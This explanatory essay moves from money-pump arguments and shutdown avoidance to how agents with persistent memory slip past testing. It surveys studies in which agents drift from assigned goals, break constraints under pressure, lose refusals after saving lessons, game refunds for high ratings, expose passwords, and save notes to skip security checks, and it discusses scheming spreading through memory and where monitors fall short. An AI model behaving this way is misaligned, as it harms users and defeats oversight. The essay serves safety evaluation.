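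Suppose an agent has a theatre ticket and 10 coins. With the same ticket, it prefers more coins to fewer. It has no preference between a theatre ticket and a football ticket, even if one of them comes with an extra coin. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, because if it valued the tickets equally, it would prefer the one with the extra coin. A dealer offers to swap the theatre ticket for a football ticket for free, then charges 1 coin to swap it back. An agent that accepts every offer it doesn't consider worse than what it has ends up with the theatre ticket and 9 coins after one round of swaps, and with the ticket and no coins after ten.

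This agent considers only what it has and what the dealer is offering, so its policy is memoryless. With memory, it could keep a list of everything it has given up and refuse any offer it considers worse than something on the list. After the first swap, the list contains the theatre ticket with 10 coins, so the agent refuses to take that ticket back with only 9. It keeps the football ticket and all its coins. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it had no preference between the two options.

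The essay *There are no coherence theorems* challenges the inference from money pumps to expected utility by appealing to agents that act consistently with their past choices. The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions whether arguments with such unrealistic assumptions can show that cyclic preferences are irrational, but it doesn't defend those preferences.

Memory also protects an agent with cyclic preferences, but the agent then has to act against a present preference. Suppose an agent prefers football to theatre, opera to football and theatre to opera, and will pay a coin for each improvement. It starts with a theatre ticket and 10 coins. Without memory, three swaps return it to the theatre ticket with 7 coins. With the list, it stops after the first swap, because the opera ticket with 8 coins is worse than the theatre ticket with 10 that it gave up.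 It refuses the opera ticket even though it would rather have that than the football ticket it is holding.

The choices of the agent with incomplete preferences now depend on its path. It will trade the theatre ticket and 10 coins for the football ticket and 10 coins, but if it starts with the football ticket and 10 coins, it will accept the theatre ticket and 9 coins. To fit both trades, a single utility function over present outcomes would have to value the theatre ticket with 9 coins at least as much as the theatre ticket with 10, but the agent prefers more coins.

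Within a single run, though, the agent may look like an ordinary utility maximiser. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to accept the first swap. It would then behave identically to an agent that tosses the coin beforehand to decide whether to prefer football or theatre for the rest of the run. An observer would have to start the agent with different tickets to find the inconsistency.

Defenders of expected utility can also count the past as part of the outcome. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. If the agent cares about what it gave up, then having a football ticket after giving up a theatre ticket is a different outcome from having had the football ticket all along. A utility function over whole histories can represent preferences like this.

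But every deterministic history-based policy maximises expected utility for some utility function over histories. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent follows the policy and 0 to all others. Even a policy that gives the dealer all 10 coins for nothing maximises expected utility in this way, so saying that an agent maximises some utility function over histories excludes no deterministic policy.

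The same freedom can remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons 11 times. The first press either turns its screen off for good or leaves it on, and each later press determines what a working screen shows next. Turning the screen off allows one sequence of images, while leaving it on allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the agent's goal ranks sequences of images, turning the screen off is best under only about one in 1,025 rearrangements of that ranking. If the goal ranks images and button presses together, 1,024 sequences follow either first press, so each is best equally often. Turner, who derived this result, concluded that optimal behaviour for such goals would tend to look like random twitching.

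A theorem about history-based policies therefore predicts nothing unless it restricts the agent's goals. For example, it could assume that the agent cares only about the tickets and coins it ends up with, though it can still use its memory to choose. Under this assumption, the money pump works only on the agent without a list.

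## Testing AI agents whose memory persists in use

A test of an AI model covers even fewer cases than a theorem does. The tester chooses the memories the model starts with, often none, and samples its behaviour for a limited number of steps. The engineer who reset the lever-puller's bit to left before every pull learned only what the agent does when the bit is set to left. When an agent keeps its memory between tasks, most of the memories it will act on don't exist until people have used it for a while.

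### How a test can miss a lasting fault

Suppose each task has a 0.1% chance of leaving an agent in a bad memory state that lasts. For example, it might save a note that it can skip a security check, and follow that note in every later task. An agent that does 100 test tasks in a row, keeping its memory throughout, reaches the bad state with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

so the test misses the fault about nine times in ten. In use, 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of agents reach the bad state within 1,000 tasks. On average, agents do about 37% of their first 1,000 tasks in that state, but only about 5% of their first 100.

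If the tester instead wipes the memory after every task, no number of tests will reveal the fault, because the note affects only later tasks.

Because the chance per task is constant here, ten agents that do 100 tasks each are as likely to reveal the fault as one agent that does 1,000. But if the bad state can arise only after the agent has saved notes from 500 tasks, no number of 100-task runs will reveal it. Even with a constant chance per task, a tester needs about 3,000 tasks without a fault to be 95% confident that the chance is below 0.1%.

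### Where language-model agents keep their memory

Most language-model agents combine a model with fixed weights and text that changes. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) sorts agent memory by use: tracking the current task, storing facts about users and projects, recording past successes and failures, and saving procedures as scripts or checklists. For testing, where the agent stores the memory matters more than how it uses it, because the location determines what stays fixed.

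| Memory | What changes in use | What usually stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The text the model reads before it responds | The weights and the program that calls the model |
| Saved notes | Files that the agent writes and later reads | The weights and the program that loads the files |
| Retrieved records | The stored records, and so which ones a search returns | The weights and the search method |
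| Weight updates | The numbers inside the model | The training procedure |

A long session can exceed the context window, and many agents then replace older text with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, warns that this can silently erase constraints. Saved notes can also change as an agent repeatedly summarises them, which *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls semantic drift. For example, a note that a user slightly prefers morning flights might become a rule to book only morning flights.

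Outsiders can't always tell which kind of memory a product uses. In 2025, a commenter on Seth Herd's essay *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) inferred that ChatGPT retrieved text from earlier sessions rather than training a separate model for each user, because it seemed either to know a fact from another session or not to know it at all. Training would probably have produced vaguer recall.

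Some agents also write their own tools or revise the sequence of steps they follow. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) treats the model, memory, tools and workflow as one changing object θ. After a task with record τ and feedback r, the agent's next version is f(θ, τ, r). Because f is a state-update function, the agent still has a fixed rule as long as f doesn't change and nothing else writes to θ.

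### Whether memory can change an agent's goals

Herd argues that developers will give agents memory because it makes them more useful. A person who couldn't form new memories could follow written instructions but would struggle in most office jobs, and he thinks agents without memory have the same problem. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gives some support for this with an agent that had frozen weights and an external memory. When the agent was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of a version with a fixed store of documents. This rose to 2.6 times when it also received corrections.

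Herd then argues that new beliefs can change how an agent applies its goals, even if the goals stay the same. Suppose an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people concludes that some AIs or animals count as people, and saves this conclusion. It would then apply its old values very differently. Only the agent state has changed, but tests run before the agent saved the conclusion may no longer be a good guide to what it will do. Herd thinks it would be hard to prevent such conclusions without also preventing useful learning.

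Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that an AI that is aligned at first, or that schemes against its developers only occasionally, could become a consistent schemer through updates to its long-term memory. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that safety training currently has the advantage of coming last, which it would lose if agents kept learning after release. Values might also spread between copies of a model through a shared memory. Developers can select training tasks with alignment in mind, but *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* notes that by default nobody does the same for the tasks an agent meets in use.

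A well-trained model might instead correct its own notes and keep its aims stable, because ordinary use probably selects for harmful values less strongly than reinforcement learning does. This argument is weaker if the developers worked hard to suppress scheming in training but did nothing about it afterwards. Herd himself says that reflection could make an agent's values more coherent, and that this might be good or bad for alignment.

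Self-correction would make a large difference to the calculation above. Suppose an agent in the bad state has a 1% chance per task of noticing the bad note and deleting it. In the long run, it enters and leaves the bad state equally often, so the share b of tasks it does there satisfies

0.001(1 − b) = 0.01b,

which gives b ≈ 9%. Without correction, the share would approach 100%. If the agent catches the note 10% of the time, b is only about 1%. But a note that says "my saved procedures are reliable" could make the agent less likely to catch the others. Much therefore depends on whether a model can still judge its memory well after that memory has gone wrong.

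### Experiments with long contexts

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep their goals over a long context. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio and was told either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, while news and emails encouraged the other goal. The drift score is how far the share of the budget spent on stocks matching the assigned goal fell, compared with a run without this pressure. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling them explicitly to ignore the competing goal greatly reduced the drift.

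The agents did worse when they had to return to a goal after pursuing another one. In these runs, they first had to seek profit temporarily, for up to 64 steps, so that they could reduce emissions later. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's investment choices showed no drift in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens (pieces of text) before the switch. However, it sometimes failed to sell all the stocks it should have.

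Context length doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, the agents mostly drifted much less. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents imitate patterns in their own record, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant. They also caution that they tested simple agents in one artificial environment.

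In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and let the model continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Across all the settings, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

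The weights were the same in both tests, so the starting memory alone changed the result. Menon and colleagues also had models continue from their own records, after reversing the goal in the original instructions. This test doesn't depend on whether a strong model would ever produce a record like GPT-4o mini's. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. GPT-5.1 adopted it immediately, so a model can resist pressure to drift and still accept a legitimate change of goal.

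*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found a similar weakness in coding agents. The agents broke constraints in their instructions more often under pressure that appealed to values such as privacy or security. Violations also rose with the number of steps, but less consistently.

Much longer runs can fail suddenly. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap*, capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovers. These meltdowns have no clear connection to the context filling up. They resemble the lasting bad state in the calculation, and a short run would usually miss them.

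### Experiments with accumulated memory

Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B before and after it saved lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. With the lessons in its context, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of a longer context.

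In the same study, a customer-service agent ran for 100 rounds and was tested on ten queries every ten rounds. It appeared stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. The agent would have passed a test at round 50. By contrast, models that retrained their own weights became less safe gradually.

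Testing agents only with empty memories can also lead to choosing the wrong one. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave small models maths problems that they could solve directly, with a penalty of 0.2, or with a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. The models kept a record of earlier results in context. One version of Qwen3-4B was trained further to use the tool. The table shows how both versions did on hard problems before and after five rounds of easy ones.

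| Model | Tool use before | Tool use after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra training | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The version with extra training did better at the start and worse at the end. Using the tool less lost it more than it gained. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5, so it lost about 0.70 per problem through lower accuracy and gained only about 0.20 from using the tool less. Larger models may handle this better, though GPT-4.1-mini also used the tool less after the easy problems.

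Plotting an agent's failures over time can be misleading, because its tasks may change too. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on a mailbox from Enron. Violations built up as the emails became more sensitive, but they also built up for an agent without memory.

The researchers therefore kept the test questions fixed and changed only the memory. They replayed a stream of office tasks and took a snapshot of the memory every 200 interactions. They then asked the agent the same 40 questions with each snapshot, without saving the answers. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the answer was unsafe, the same model without memory answered safely, and the unsafe content could be traced to the retrieved text. In one example, the memory had merged two employees' severance payments into a range of £15,000 to £25,000, and the agent promised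 a third employee £20,000.

One study compared eight memory designs in two artificial offices, a medical practice and a university registrar. Designs that searched widely through old records reached violation rates of about 0.3 to 0.5, while a design that kept only recent records mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. Violation rates still rose when the order of past interactions was shuffled, so the content of the memory seems to matter more than its order.

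The rates don't estimate how often such agents fail in use, because the researchers chose questions on which at least one design had failed in a pilot. The measure also counts harm that memory caused but not harm it prevented. But the agents with memory also committed more violations overall on ordinary streams of tasks.

The same researchers tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, programs that give a language model access to a user's files and keep its memory in plain text files. They added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless developer notes to the memory and checked whether the agent exposed passwords while following one of its own saved procedures. Exposure increased with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and program. GPT-5.4 reached an exposure rate of 0.10 on OpenClaw but 0.30 on SecLaw, so testing a model in one program may not show how it behaves in another.

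Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether stored notes about a user's personality, such as impatience or concern about costs, affected the settings an agent chose for unrelated tools. Across eight models, these notes worsened the settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral notes, which controlled for the effect of having any memory at all. The content of the notes therefore mattered, although the scenarios were built to expose the problem.

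### Tests for agents that change

The most direct test is a long run that keeps the agent's memory throughout. *Momento* (2026) notes that many agent benchmarks still cover only one session. Some now cover more, such as *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), whose test set has 20 users and 500 sessions. The main drawback of long runs is the time they take, because an agent has to do its tasks in order. If each task takes ten minutes, 1,000 tasks take about a week. Running several copies in parallel shows how much the results vary, but doesn't shorten the longest run.

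A tester can save this time by starting from memories that agents have built up in use. In the example above, 63% of agents are in the bad state after 1,000 tasks, so if the tester copies the memories of three randomly chosen agents, there is a 95% chance that at least one is bad. This takes few tests only because users have already supplied the 3,000 tasks, and some of those users will have been exposed to the fault. Real memories may also contain private information. Artificial memories avoid both problems but may not resemble what agents store in use.

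Snapshots can also help find the harmful note. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) freezes an agent's notes at a set point and compares its results on later tasks with and without a single entry. With 50 notes, ten tasks and five repeats, this takes 2,500 runs, plus the runs with the complete notes. The comparison can also miss a harmful note when another note causes the same fault, because removing only one of them changes nothing.

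Retesting after updates shows whether an agent has changed since its last test. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continuing to train an existing model, recommends comparing the new version with the original on both the abilities the training targeted and those it didn't. The total testing effort grows in proportion to the number of updates. *Learning on the Job* lists a new round of safety tests among the burdens of every weight update. Agents with fixed weights need retesting too, since the coding agent's refusals fell by 45 percentage points without any weight update. An agent that saves a note after every task can't realistically be fully tested each time, so its operators have to choose how often to test it and accept the risk between tests.

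A score alone may also not reveal what an agent has learned. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) follows an agent that converts databases from one system to another, and repeats the same test after every 50 stored experiences. The agent's score rose from 0.141 to 0.155 in what looked like steady learning, but one of the increases came when the agent switched strategy on the whole test, while none of its stored experiences had been verified.

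Operators can use such tests to decide which updates to accept. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) warns that a check that rejects every update lets no harmful ones through but also stops the agent from learning. It therefore recommends counting the useful updates that the check rejects, along with its errors and the resources needed to gather the evidence. The agent may also adapt to test questions that are reused. Fresh questions avoid this but take more resources to produce.

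The most ambitious approach evaluates the learning rule as a whole. The tester gives many copies of the agent different sequences of experience, including some that reward bad behaviour, and measures how often the copies end up in a bad state and whether they recover. The refund experiment did this on a small scale. The learning rule is the right thing to test because it stays fixed while the memory changes. But the test needs realistic simulated users and many long runs, and its results may not apply to experiences unlike the simulated ones. Testers would also have to repeat it if they changed the model or the method of searching the memory.

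Operators can reduce testing by limiting how far memory can develop. If they wipe it after every 100 tasks, an agent in the original example does about 5% of its tasks in the bad state, and test runs of 100 tasks cover every length of memory it can reach. But wiping also erases everything useful the agent has learned. A monitor that checks retrieved text before the agent responds is less drastic. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor caught 97% of memory-induced violations in the medical practice and 98% at the registrar, but its other scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false.
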